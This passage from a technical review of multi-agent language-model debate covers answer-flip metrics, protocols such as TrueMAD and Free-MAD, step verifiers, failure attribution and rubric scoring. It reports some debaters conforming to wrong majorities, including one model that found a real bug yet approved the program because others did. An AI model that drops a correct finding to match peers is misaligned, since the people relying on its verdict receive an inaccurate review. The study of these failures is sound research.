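For Qwen, the gap was smaller in debate (5.7 points) than when the models revised alone (9.3 points), yet the vote was less accurate. The pattern was the same for Llama, although the difference in vote accuracy was not statistically significant. The gap can shrink because the vote gets more questions right or because there are fewer questions that any debater gets right, and here there were fewer such questions. The gap is therefore a bad score to optimize by itself, since a group that was unanimously wrong on every question would have no gap.

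Ministral's result on GSM-Hard may be due more to the 350-token limit on responses than to persuasion. When Bertalanič and Fortuna tried the same limit on their other benchmark, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, Ministral wrote so much after reading the other responses that 82% of its answers were cut off or otherwise unusable. They raised the limit to 1,024 tokens there but kept 350 for GSM-Hard. In the GSM-Hard debates, Ministral debaters lost 70% of their right answers from one round to the next but adopted the group's most common answer only 26.5% of the time, which fits truncated responses better than conformity.

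With the longer limit, at least one Ministral debater was right on 81.0% of the multiple-choice questions, and the vote was right on 62.0%. Luck inflates the first figure, because ten independent random guesses among four options would include the right one 94% of the time. A right answer somewhere in the group therefore does not mean that any debater worked it out.

On GSM-Hard, the Qwen debaters' group vote was more accurate in the control, where they revised alone, than after debate, although their answer changes during debate seem to favour it. Between rounds of debate, they corrected 18.8% of their wrong answers and lost only 6.9% of their right ones. The vote after debate reached 58.8%, compared with 25.6% for a single first attempt. Individual debaters were also right slightly more often in the last round of debate than after revising alone (56.1% against 54.0%).

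### Correction rates and TrueMAD

The two percentages for Qwen account for the number of answers that could have flipped, which raw counts do not. Bao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Answer Sharing*, combine such rates into a single ratio and add two measures of how majorities and minorities behave. They use all three to evaluate TrueMAD, a protocol that adds a step to symmetric debate. Before each revision, each of the four debaters writes advice to each of the other three. The advice can support the other debater's reasoning, rebut it, refine it or ask a question. Each debater then revises its answer using the responses and the advice, and gives five answers in all.

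Besides grading the messages with a rubric, Bao and colleagues compute three measures from the answers alone. Correction preference compares how readily debaters fix wrong answers with how readily they lose right ones:

$$\text{correction preference}=\frac{p_{W\to R}}{p_{R\to W}}$$

Here $p_{W\to R}$ is the probability that a wrong answer becomes right in the next round, and $p_{R\to W}$ is the probability that a right answer becomes wrong.

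Selective escape applies when at least three of the four debaters share an answer. Let $w_t$ be the probability that a debater in a wrong majority leaves it in round $t$, and $c_t$ the same probability for a right majority. Over $T$ rounds,

$$\text{selective escape}=\frac{(w_2-c_2)+(w_3-c_3)+\cdots+(w_T-c_T)}{T-1}.$$

If debaters leave wrong majorities 15% of the time and right ones 5% of the time, the score is 10 percentage points. Subtracting the second rate prevents a group from scoring well just by changing answers often.

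The remaining measure is spread from a lone correct debater. If $k^t$ is the number of debaters with the right answer in round $t$, it equals

$$\Pr(k^t>1\mid k^{t-1}=1),$$

the probability that a round with exactly one right debater leads to a round with more than one.

Bao and colleagues tested the protocol with Qwen3-30B-A3B on 90 competition mathematics problems (AIME), 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and 200 questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Each cell gives the result for ordinary debate, then for TrueMAD:

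| Benchmark | Debaters right in the last round | Correction preference | Selective escape (points) | Spread from a lone correct debater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 29.8% → 35.4% | 0.85 → 1.96 | 4.6 → 7.1 | 25.0% → 55.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 54.1% → 58.0% | 1.28 → 1.65 | 3.7 → 6.6 | 25.4% → 32.4% |
| TruthfulQA | 77.9% → 79.3% | 4.31 → 4.81 | 2.1 → 8.8 | 14.1% → 25.0% |

In ordinary debate on AIME, right answers were more likely to become wrong than wrong answers were to be corrected. With TrueMAD, wrong answers were almost twice as likely to be corrected as right answers were to become wrong.

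Accuracy can fall even when correction preference is above 1. Suppose debaters start with 100 wrong answers and 300 right ones. They correct 20 of the wrong answers (20%) and change 30 of the right ones to wrong ones (10%). Correction preference, the ratio of these two rates, is 2, but the number of right answers falls from 300 to 290.

The ratio needed to break even depends on accuracy. If a share $a$ of the answers is right, accuracy rises when $(1-a)\,p_{W\to R}$ is greater than $a\,p_{R\to W}$, which means

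$$\frac{p_{W\to R}}{p_{R\to W}}>\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

In the example, $a$ is 0.75, so the ratio would have to exceed 3. If the martingale result of Choi and colleagues held exactly, the expected numbers of flips in the two directions would be equal, and the ratio would equal the break-even value.

Applying this formula to ordinary debate gives a different picture of the three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Right in round 2 | Break-even ratio | Measured ratio | Right in round 5 |
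|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 27.7% | 0.38 | 0.85 | 29.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 53.2% | 1.13 | 1.28 | 54.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 77.5% | 3.45 | 4.31 | 77.9% |

Bao and colleagues treat the correction preference of 0.85 on AIME as unfavourable, but accuracy still rose because wrong answers outnumbered right ones by more than two to one. Correction preference on TruthfulQA was about five times higher, at 4.31, but accuracy rose less. The measure is most useful for comparing two protocols on the same questions at similar accuracy. Differences between benchmarks mostly reflect which one is easier.

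Selective escape and the measure of spread also need careful interpretation. A debater that leaves a wrong majority may move to another wrong answer, so Bao and colleagues read selective escape together with the other two measures. In the measure of spread, the three wrong debaters may disagree with one another, so the lone correct debater is not always resisting a majority. On multiple-choice questions, some of what is counted as spread will be lucky guesses.

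Grouping questions by how many debaters first answered correctly gives clearer evidence that TrueMAD helps when most of the group is wrong. On GPQA-Diamond questions that at most one debater first answered correctly, accuracy in the last round was 9.8% with ordinary debate and 17.2% with TrueMAD. On those that at least three first answered correctly, it was 93.7% with ordinary debate and 93.2% with TrueMAD.

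TrueMAD also makes twelve extra calls to the model before each revision, and this extra computation could explain part of the gain. To test this, Bao and colleagues gave each debater three critiques it had written of its own answer, which takes the same number of calls. Accuracy on AIME rose from 29.8% to 33.3%, compared with 35.4% for TrueMAD. Most of the improvement on AIME therefore did not require advice from other debaters. The remaining two points are uncertain because TrueMAD's results varied by about that much between runs. Advice from others mattered more on TruthfulQA, where self-critique lowered accuracy to 75.2%.

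### Scoring every round instead of the last

A vote after the last round ignores all the earlier answers. Cui, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FREE-MAD*, use the flips themselves to choose the group's answer. Each possible answer has a score, which changes throughout the debate:

- Every debater's opening answer earns 20 points.
- In debate round $k$, a debater that keeps its answer adds $20/(k+1)$ points to it.
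- A debater that switches takes points from its old answer and adds points to its new one. The weights for these two changes are 25 and 30, again divided by $k+1$.
- The answer with the highest score wins, and a random choice settles ties.

The rule treats a switch as a sign that the debater has found a better answer. To make this assumption more plausible, one version of Free-MAD tells debaters to look for flaws in the other responses and to switch only if their own answer is clearly wrong. Later rounds get less weight because Cui and colleagues expect conformity to grow as debaters read more messages.

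Suppose three of four debaters open with one answer and the fourth with another. Under Free-MAD, the first answer then leads 60 points to 20. If one of the three switches to the second answer in the next round, a vote would be tied two to two. Free-MAD still picks the first answer by 22.5 points, because the three kept answers add a net 10 points to its lead and the switch subtracts 27.5. If two of the three switch, the kept answers cancel out, the switches subtract 55 points, and the second answer wins by 15. The scores are the same whatever the debaters' reasons for switching.

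Cui and colleagues compared four combinations of prompt and decision rule on eight benchmarks, with one round of debate after the opening answers:

| | Vote on the last round | Score over every round |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate prompt | 54.1% | 61.4% |
| Prompt that discourages conformity | 55.7% | 64.4% |

Scoring every round added 7 to 9 points, and the prompt added 2 to 3. But on logic and knowledge questions, the scoring rule worked better with the ordinary prompt. Cui and colleagues attribute this to debaters that lacked the relevant knowledge and changed their answers more or less at random.

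Some of the gain from scoring may come from breaking ties. Most groups had four debaters, and Cui and colleagues point out that when debaters are evenly split, a vote has to pick an answer at random or take the first one. None of the four combinations is a vote on the opening answers, and such a vote beat debate on average in the tests by Choi and colleagues. The results therefore show that the early answers contain useful information, but not that a group needs to debate to use it.

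### How quickly disagreement disappears

Early answers may also be worth keeping because they show where the group is unsure. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026), seven models from seven companies decided whether programs were correct. Each model first decided alone. In each of three further rounds, it read the other six models' verdicts and short excerpts of their reasoning, then decided again. Running each program on a full set of tests showed which verdicts were right.

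| Round | Unanimous verdicts | Programs with a 4–3 split | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 39.5% | 10 | 91.8% |
| 1 | 95.2% | 2 | 92.4% |
| 2 | 98.6% | 0 | 92.4% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 0 | 92.4% |

One round of debate removed almost all the disagreement but barely changed accuracy. Before debate, the majority was wrong on 24 of the 291 programs, and at least one model dissented on 16 of those. After three rounds, the majority was wrong on 22, and all 22 wrong verdicts were unanimous. Checking only the verdicts on which the models disagreed would have caught two-thirds of the errors before debate and none after three rounds.

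Shu also tried replacing one model's vote with the result of running the program on a fifth of the tests. Before debate, this changed the majority verdict in 8 of 2,037 substitutions, each time for the better. After one round of debate, it never changed the verdict. A single vote can change the outcome only when the group is split 4–3, and few such splits remained after debate.

Of the flips in the first round, 96.3% went towards the majority that the model had just seen. This sounds like strong evidence of conformity, but a verdict here can only be "correct" or "incorrect". A dissenter that changes its mind for any reason joins the majority. Shu's controls are more informative. They repeated the first round of debate on 280 programs while changing what the models saw:

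| What each model saw before deciding again | Share of debate's rise in unanimity |
|---|---|
| Only a request to take a second look | 80% |
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 69% |
| The others' real verdicts without reasons | 92% |
| The others' real verdicts and reasoning | 100% |

Most of the agreement would have formed without any communication between the models. Showing them the reasoning along with the verdicts, rather than the verdicts alone, raised unanimity by only 4.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.1). When the displayed verdicts were random, 89.5% of the models that changed their verdict still switched to the displayed majority. However, 82% of the random verdicts were "correct", so the majority verdict was nearly always "correct" too, and some of those models might have switched to it anyway.

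These results come from the easier programs. Shu started with 600 and dropped any for which a model's response lacked a readable verdict, which left 291 for the comparison across rounds. Of the programs dropped in the first round of debate, 31.1% had begun with a 4–3 split, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. A test on 141 mathematics problems gave a similar result, with one round of debate raising unanimity from 73.8% to 97.2% and the number of unanimous errors from one to seven.

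Debate was slightly harmful in another test with right-or-wrong verdicts. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had groups of three small models decide whether a solution was correct and then critique one another's verdicts. No group beat its strongest member working alone. The best group reached 87.0%, compared with 87.8% for the single model. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a bare verdict gives debaters little to exchange, so a critique can pass on a confident mistake.

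### Identical flips with different reasons

In the coat debate, B and C look the same under every answer-based measure. Both changes of answer count as corrections and as cases of the correct answer spreading from the one debater who had it, although only C gave a reason other than agreement.

Flips from right to wrong are ambiguous in the same way. In one of Shu's debates, a model found a real bug in a program but then accepted the program, explaining that "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation". This counts as one flip, just as it would if a mistaken argument had persuaded the model that the bug was harmless.

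Models also change their answers spontaneously, so some flips would have happened without any exchange. Controls can estimate how many, but they cannot identify the cause of an individual flip. Changes in reasoning that leave the answer the same are even harder to detect because they produce no flip to count. For example, A could have kept $66 in round two but replaced its calculation with an appeal to the other debaters.

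## Experiments that check each step of the reasoning

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) uses a logic puzzle whose answer consists of several conclusions, each of which can be marked right or wrong. This lets a researcher see which conclusion a debater got wrong and whether the other debaters corrected it.

### The Knight-Knave-Spy puzzle

Each player in the puzzle is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. The solver reads the players' statements and a truthful hint, then works out everyone's role. Wu and colleagues assembled 1,800 puzzles with four to nine players. One of the smallest has four statements and a hint:

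- Rachel says that she and Violet have the same role.
- Violet says that Rachel is telling the truth.
- Olivia says that exactly one of Violet and Rachel is telling the truth.
- Peter says that exactly one of two claims is true: (1) the number of knaves is even; (2) an odd number of Rachel, Violet and Olivia are lying.
- The hint is that there is exactly one spy.

The solution takes four steps:

1. Violet vouches for Rachel, so they are either both truthful or both lying. Olivia's statement is therefore false, which makes her a knave or the spy.
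2. Suppose Rachel and Violet are both lying. Their roles then differ, so one is a knave and the other is the spy, and Olivia is a knave. All three are lying, so claim 2 is true. If Peter is a knight, there are two knaves, both claims are true, and he is lying. If he is a knave, there are three knaves, only claim 2 is true, and he is telling the truth. Both are impossible, so Rachel and Violet must be truthful.
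3. They therefore share a role, and since there is only one spy, both are knights.
4. Olivia is the only liar of the three, so claim 2 is true. If she were the spy, Peter would be a knight or a knave, and both fail as they did in step 2. Olivia is therefore a knave, and Peter is the spy, who happens to be telling the truth.

A guess at one player's role is right about a third of the time. The hint leaves 32 possible combinations of roles, so a guess at the whole solution is right only 3% of the time. A fully correct solution is therefore much better evidence of reasoning than one correct role, but it doesn't prove that the argument was sound. A debater could assume that Rachel and Violet are truthful, skip step 2 and still get all four roles right.

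### Debating one player at a time

The debate follows the structure of the puzzle:

1. Each debater works alone, assigns a role to every player and rates its confidence.
2. The debaters discuss one player. Each proposes a role, lists the debaters it agrees and disagrees with, and gives reasons.
3. Each debater submits a revised solution for all the players.
4. The second and third steps repeat for every other player.
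5. The debaters submit final solutions, and a majority vote settles each role. A supervising model such as GPT-5 decides any role without a majority.

One instruction fits the puzzle badly. While discussing one player, debaters must not consider the other players' roles, although Peter's role depends on theirs.

Wu and colleagues started from a standard setup with three debaters, hidden confidence ratings and one pass through the players in a fixed order. They varied six factors: the number of debaters, the mix of models, whether debaters saw one another's confidence, who chose the order, the number of passes and the size of the puzzle. To form teams, they first measured each model's accuracy and confidence on 100 six-player puzzles.

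| Team | Debaters | What it combines |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced (standard) | GPT-5-nano, Qwen-Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | A strong, a medium and a weak model |
| Stress test | GPT-5-mini, Qwen-Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | A weak model that is more confident than its teammates |
| Diverse | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini | A wide range of accuracy and confidence |
| Mixed strong | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini | Three strong models |
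| Identical strong | Three copies of GPT-5-nano | One strong model |
| Identical weak | Three copies of GPT-4.1-mini | One weak model |

They also set three criteria for a good process. "Inclusive deliberation" means debaters respond to one another's arguments and do not silence a minority. "Rationale over assertion" means debaters change position because of valid arguments, not because of others' confidence or how many others disagree. "Advancement of understanding" means the exchange corrects errors and does more than pool independent guesses.

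### What made the solutions better

Accuracy rose steeply during the debates:

| Players in the puzzle | Group's solution right, before → after | Average debater right, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.3% → 69.3% | 35.3% → 77.1% |
| 6 | 6.0% → 46.7% | 27.1% → 55.6% |
| 8 | 3.3% → 36.0% | 22.7% → 44.9% |

Wu and colleagues credit debate with these gains, but they did not run a control in which each model reflects independently. In a four-player puzzle, each debater writes six complete solutions, and some of the improvement may come from the extra attempts. The vote also did worse than the average debater at every size, before and after debate, possibly because two weak models can outvote a strong one.

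The strength of the models mattered most. In a regression on 745 debates, each additional percentage point in a team's initial accuracy on the roles was associated with about 0.6 points more in its final accuracy. The mixed strong team did slightly better than three copies of one strong model. Changing the order, the number of passes or the visibility of confidence made almost no difference for the team of identical weak models, and none of these factors had a significant effect across all teams. Adding a fourth debater was associated with a gain of 6.6 points, but Wu and colleagues always added the strongest model, so the gain may reflect that model's ability rather than the size of the group.

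Final accuracy on the roles was also 8.5 points higher in debates that began without a clear majority, other things being equal, although agents agreed less along the way.

### Wrong majorities and sound reasons

A debater that started a round in a correct majority was still right at the end more than 97% of the time. Among debaters in a wrong majority, the correction rate was 34.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% for GPT-5-mini and only 3.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in the balanced team.

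Wu and colleagues conclude that majority pressure suppresses correction, but a weak model in a wrong majority may keep its answer because it can't solve the puzzle. Outnumbered debaters provide a better test of majority pressure. They kept a right answer more readily than they corrected a wrong one, the opposite of what would happen if they usually deferred to the majority. Even a debater that gives in may retain its earlier reasoning. Ni (2026) found in *Silent Dissent* that some models that yielded to a unanimous majority still represented their original intermediate step internally.

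Agents rarely switched from a wrong majority to the right answer, but these switches had the largest positive weight in a regression that predicted how many roles a group got right. The weight grew with the size of the puzzle. Some positive weight is expected, because a group with a wrong majority will get that role wrong unless somebody switches.

To test whether sound reasons led to corrections, Wu and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 rate the debaters' reasons for agreeing and disagreeing from 1 to 4. A debater got 2 if it only noted that another's answer differed from its own, 3 if it identified a real error but explained it badly, and 4 if it also explained the error correctly. Debaters that acted on reasons rated 3 or 4 ended up right more than 90% of the time. Those that did not ended up right less than 55% of the time for every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

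The comparison supports the conclusion that valid reasoning drives improvement, but the rating depends partly on whether the answer is correct. DeepSeek-R1 had the correct solution when it rated the debaters, and it was instructed to give a 2 to a debater that disputes correct reasoning. Debaters that follow highly rated reasons will therefore tend to be right even if the quality of the argument had no effect on them.

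In eight-player puzzles, teammates who received good reasons from GPT-5-mini were right 80% of the time, compared with 93% for those who received them from the weaker GPT-4.1-mini. Wu and colleagues call this a paradox and suggest that weak models cannot recognize a good argument. But GPT-4.1-mini debated alongside the strong Gemini 2.5 Flash, while GPT-5-mini had the weak Flash-Lite, so the gap is little evidence of which model gives better advice.

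### From puzzles to open-ended questions

A puzzle tests whether debaters can repair a faulty deduction. It contains all the facts they need, so an error cannot come from missing knowledge, and it has only one defensible answer.

It can't show how well debaters weigh uncertain evidence. In the vacation debate of Irving and colleagues, warm weather and a late passport both matter, and no rule determines how much. The player-by-player format also sets what debaters discuss, whereas on an open question they may never raise the most important consideration. Wu and colleagues limit their three criteria to tasks with verifiable answers for this reason. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, note that debates about policy or city planning often have no such answer, so "wrong majority" has no clear meaning. Weak models' difficulty in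 judging arguments probably carries over to these debates, but the correction rates may not.

### Checking a chain without an answer key

Many tasks have a final answer to check but no answer key for the steps. Early automatic measures compared pieces of text. *ROSCOE* (2022) turns each step into a vector that represents its meaning and can compare these vectors with those of a reference solution. Its missing-step score, for example, falls when a step in the reference has no close match in the model's chain. This comparison can overlook a decisive error, because "take 15% off $80" and "take 25% off $80" are almost the same sentence.

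*ReCEval* (2023) treats a chain as an informal proof and scores two properties of each step. A step is correct if it follows from the question and the earlier steps, and informative if it adds something that helps reach the chain's answer. B's remark that it has reviewed the other solutions is uninformative because it adds nothing to the calculation. C's $8 tax on the original price is incorrect, but it counts as informative because it helps reach C's wrong answer of $68.

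Researchers then trained models to assess each reasoning step. *ScalePRM* (2025) distinguishes outcome reward models, which assess only whether the final answer is correct, from process reward models, which assess every step, sometimes after writing out their reasons. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) traces modern process reward models to 2023, when Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, a large set of step labels. Later projects, such as Math-Shepherd, cut the cost of labelling by automating it.

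A general-purpose model can also act as a step verifier if it has suitable instructions. *PRISM* (2026) asks one to mark each step +1, 0 or −1, and to give −1 to any later step that depends on a mistake. C's first message in the coat debate would get these marks:

| Step | Mark |
|---|---|
| 25% off $80 leaves $60 | +1 |
| 10% tax on $80 is $8 | −1 |
| $60 + $8 = $68 | −1, because it uses the $8 |

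In the usual test, a verifier must find the first wrong step or report that there is none. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) separates the possible failures: accepting a flawed solution, rejecting a sound one, and noticing that a solution is flawed but picking the wrong step. *Hard2Verify* (2025), which covers open-ended problems in advanced mathematics, also scores the verdict on every step and on the whole response. The whole-response score is the least strict, because a verifier gets credit for rejecting a flawed solution even if its reason is wrong.

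Finding the first error in a chain of reasoning remains difficult even for strong verifiers, according to *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that most verifier training has focused on mathematics and general reasoning. Its own verifier, which checks the reasoning behind software tests, judged 77.1% of steps correctly. If its mistakes were independent, it would judge every step of a ten-step chain correctly only 7% of the time. This per-step accuracy may be enough to compare averages over many chains, but not to certify a single chain.

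Steps are also harder to check in a debate because they may depend on another agent's message. C's correction cites A's point about the reduced price, so a verifier that reads only C's message cannot check whether C represented A fairly.

### Finding the responsible agent and step

When a team of models fails, an evaluator has to find out which model made the mistake as well as where it occurred in the log. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, created the Who&When dataset to test whether a model can identify both. It contains 184 annotated failures from 127 systems. Most of these systems come from an algorithm that assembles a team for each question, and one, Magentic-One, is hand-built. The members of these teams, called agents, divide up work such as browsing the web and reading files rather than debating each other.

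The target is the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. If $C(\tau)$ is the set of all pairs of agent $i$ and step $t$ whose correction would rescue the failed run $\tau$, the target is

$$(i^*,t^*)=\arg\min_{(i,t)\in C(\tau)} t.$$

Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the logs and were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o in several ways. GPT-4o was best at naming the agent when it read the whole log at once, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. It was best at naming the step when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first apparent mistake, but its accuracy reached only 14.2%. Random choices would average 20.6% for the agent and 11.6% for the step.

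Later methods do much better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces information backwards from the failure and looks for agents stuck in a loop. This gives up to four candidate steps, and a model then judges which repair would have prevented the failure. *ReCast* (2026) trains a small network on another model's internal representations of the steps. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) only prompts newer models.

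| Method, without the correct answer | Algorithm-generated teams: agent / step | Hand-built team: agent / step |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% / 19.1% | 12.0% / 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole log (Zhang and colleagues) | 51.1% / 13.5% | 53.4% / 3.5% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time (Zhang and colleagues) | 26.0% / 15.3% | 32.8% / 8.8% |
| GPT-4o with error tracing (Liao and colleagues) | 66.7% / 50.0% | 74.1% / 32.8% |
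| *ReCast* | not reported / 45.4% | not reported / 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted (Zheng and colleagues) | 65.1% / 52.4% | 67.9% / 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted (Zheng and colleagues) | 61.9% / 46.0% | 78.6% / 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted (Zheng and colleagues) | 66.7% / 50.8% | 82.1% / 35.7% |

The percentages from Zheng and colleagues are consistent with samples of about 63 and 28 logs, roughly half the dataset, so small differences from the other rows mean little. Even so, prompting a newer model now works about as well as an elaborate procedure built on GPT-4o. The step is still much harder to identify than the agent, especially in the hand-built team's longer logs.

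High scores on one dataset may not carry over to another. *ReCast* trained on some of the logs in Who&When Pro, a later dataset, and located the annotated step in 91.4% of the test logs. Its accuracy was less than half that on the algorithm-generated logs in Who&When, for which it trained on separate data.

Some of the remaining errors may be reasonable disagreements with the labels. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently mark every step that contributed to failure in 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. For example, one expert might expect a team to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) adds that several errors often combine to cause a failure,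 and that annotators cannot rerun a log to check whether fixing one error would have prevented it.

Researchers can rerun an agent's failed attempt if its environment is simulated. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) restore a failed run to the moment before a chosen step, replace one action and let the same agent continue five times. Because an agent sometimes recovers by itself, they also replay the original action and subtract its success rate from that of the repair. On 62 failures in a simulated retailer's back office, the best model's repairs raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. This method measures whether a repair works, but a successful repair may not identify the earliest cause of the failure.

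The idea of a decisive error fits debates less well than it fits teams that divide up work. Suppose the three debaters in the coat example had voted straight after round one, when B and C both had $68. Correcting either one would have given $66 a majority, so whichever of them wrote first would have made the decisive error under the definition. If all three had answered $68, no single correction would have changed the vote, and the debate would have had no decisive error.

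*M3MAD-Bench* (2026) instead sorts failed debates by type. Its researchers read 100 of them and classed 65% as "collective delusion", in which debaters reinforce one another's false assumptions. In another 17%, a debater gave the right answer but the final decision didn't adopt it. In the rest, a correct debater conformed to a wrong consensus, or the discussion deteriorated through repetition or lost its format. Because collective delusion involves several debaters, blaming one agent would misdescribe most of these failures.

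## Scoring each debater separately with a rubric

Step checking works best on puzzles and calculations. It can miss that an argument about an essay is vague or cites little of the text. For such arguments, researchers use a rubric scorer, a language model that grades each debater's reasoning on listed criteria. The scorer may also decide the answer.

### Three criteria and a critical-failure flag

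Keramati and colleagues designed a rubric for their debates between a Constructor and an Auditor. They tested it on student essays that human graders had marked for separate traits. For each essay and trait, the Constructor argues that the essay is strong, the Auditor argues that it is weak, and neither proposes a mark.

The scorer receives the debater's original instructions, the definition of the trait, the essay and the debater's message. It then gives a mark from 1 to 3 on each criterion:

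| Criterion | What earns a 3 | What earns a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Stays in role and completes every required part | Departs from the instructions seriously or repeatedly |
| Justification quality | Several claims, with clear reasoning from evidence to conclusion | Assertions with little or no explanation |
| Evidence grounding | At least two precise references to the essay | Vague evidence or none |

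The scorer also raises a flag for a critical failure, which can be invented evidence, a severe contradiction, an explicit breach of the debater's role or incoherent text. The total is

$$Q=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the scorer raises the flag,}\\ s_{\text{instruction}}+s_{\text{justification}}+s_{\text{evidence}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the Constructor argues that a story about patience is well organized. Its message stays in role (3) and quotes two passages (3), but the reasoning is repetitive (2), so the message scores 8. If one of the quotations does not appear in the story, the total drops to 0, while a vague message with the lowest mark on every criterion still gets 3.

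Scoring invented evidence below vagueness is reasonable, because a reader who trusts a false quotation is worse off than one who learns nothing. But a debater can also get 0 for breaking a rule of its role, even if its reasoning is sound, so the scorer's description of the failure is needed to tell whether a 0 reflects bad reasoning.

The instructions tell the scorer not to judge whether the debater's position is correct. This separates reasoning from answers better than the puzzle experiment of Wu and colleagues, where the scorer had the correct solution. But the Constructor must leave out the essay's weaknesses, so a 9 shows only that it argued one side well, not that it weighed the essay fairly.

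### Token probabilities as a predictor of the score

Rubric scoring requires an extra model call for every message. Keramati and colleagues looked for a signal that takes less computation in the probabilities the debater produces. The logarithm of a token's probability is 0 when the probability is 1 and becomes more negative as the probability falls. For example, tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 have log-probabilities of −0.11, −0.22 and −2.30, with a mean of −0.88 and a range of 2.20.

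The researchers calculated the mean, median, range, slope and other statistics over whole messages and over parts of them, such as the first few tokens or the final half. GPT-4o-mini wrote the messages and GPT-5-mini scored them. The table shows how strongly the best statistic correlated with each mark, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that both put the messages in the same order:

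| What the statistic predicts | Constructor | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.384 | 0.170 |
| Justification quality | 0.319 | 0.231 |
| Evidence grounding | 0.289 | 0.103 |
| Total score | 0.350 | 0.202 |
| **Mean correlation** | **0.335** | **0.177** |
| Critical failure (AUROC) | 0.804 | 0.634 |

The last row uses a different measure, AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen flagged message looks riskier than a randomly chosen unflagged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Probabilities predicted the Constructor's critical failures fairly well but the Auditor's poorly. They carried little information about ordinary quality. Based on the squared mean correlations, they account for about 11% of the variation in the rankings for the Constructor and 3% for the Auditor.

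Even these figures are inflated, because each is the best result from a sweep over many statistics and parts of the message, chosen separately for each role and criterion. A researcher who picked one statistic in advance and applied it to new essays should expect a weaker correlation.

A companion paper by Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026), *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate*, gives separate results for the two sets of essays, one of stories about patience and the other of true stories about laughter. Nine of the ten individual figures in the table above are simply the averages of those results, so the companion paper is a closer look at the same experiment and not a replication. (The exception is the Auditor's justification quality, where the two sets average 0.249.)

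The Auditor's marks correlated best with the range of the first three log-probabilities in both sets. This supports the companion paper's conclusion that the first few tokens are consistently the best predictor, but the Constructor's marks support it in only one set. On the patience stories, the median log-probability over the whole message best predicted all of the Constructor's marks, with a correlation of 0.379 for the total.

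It is also unclear why three tokens should predict the quality of an argument the debater has barely begun. Keramati and colleagues point out that messages differ most in confidence at the start and then settle into similar patterns. This explains why the opening can separate messages statistically, but a later mistake cannot affect the probabilities there. They may instead reflect how difficult the essay is to discuss, or how conventional the opening phrase is.

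The difference between the roles may come from the mistakes each tends to make. The Constructor often overstated its evidence, to varying degrees. The Auditor's most common fault was commenting on the placeholders that replace names in the essays, although its instructions said to ignore them. A debater either does this or doesn't, so the Auditor's scores varied less, which left less variation to predict. Inventing evidence may also require less likely tokens than commenting on a placeholder does. If these explanations are right, the gap has more to do with these anonymized essays than with supporting and criticizing in general.

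The scores also varied too little to leave much to predict. GPT-5-mini gave the top mark to 76.5% of messages for instruction following, 79.3% for justification quality and 93.1% for evidence grounding. When nearly every message gets full marks on a criterion, the scores can identify rare failures but can't rank the messages that got full marks.

Keramati and colleagues planned to test mathematics and factual questions as well, to compare several scorers, and to check whether well-scored debates end in more accurate answers. The results so far cover only essay scoring with a single scorer and do not include the comparison with accuracy.

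### Choosing the answer with the best-scored arguments

Bilgin and colleagues use rubric scores to decide the debate. Their scorer, GPT-5-mini, reads all the messages from a round and gives each one 0 to 5 points for factual grounding, logical structure, evidence quality, clarity, relevance of the premises, sufficiency of the premises, handling of counterarguments and specificity. The maximum is 40. The procedure is:

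1. If all debaters agree after round one, the debate ends without any scoring.
2. Otherwise, the scorer grades every argument, and each answer receives the mean score of the debaters that gave it.
3. The debaters revise their arguments, and the scorer grades them again.
4. If the same answer leads in both rounds, it wins. If the leader changes or there is a tie, the first answer to reach a majority in either round wins.

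Suppose that in the coat debate, the two round-one arguments for $68 score 30 and 22, and the only argument for $66 scores 29. The mean for $68 is 26, so $66 leads despite having fewer supporters.

The result is correct here only because one debater argued badly for $68. The best single argument was also for $68, and without the debater that scored 22, that answer would have led by 30 to 29. An answer can therefore lose its lead because another debater supports it badly. This is a real risk in debate, since a debater that conforms may write little more than "I agree" and lower the mean of the answer it joins. Taking the highest score for each answer would avoid the problem, but one generous mark could then decide the debate.

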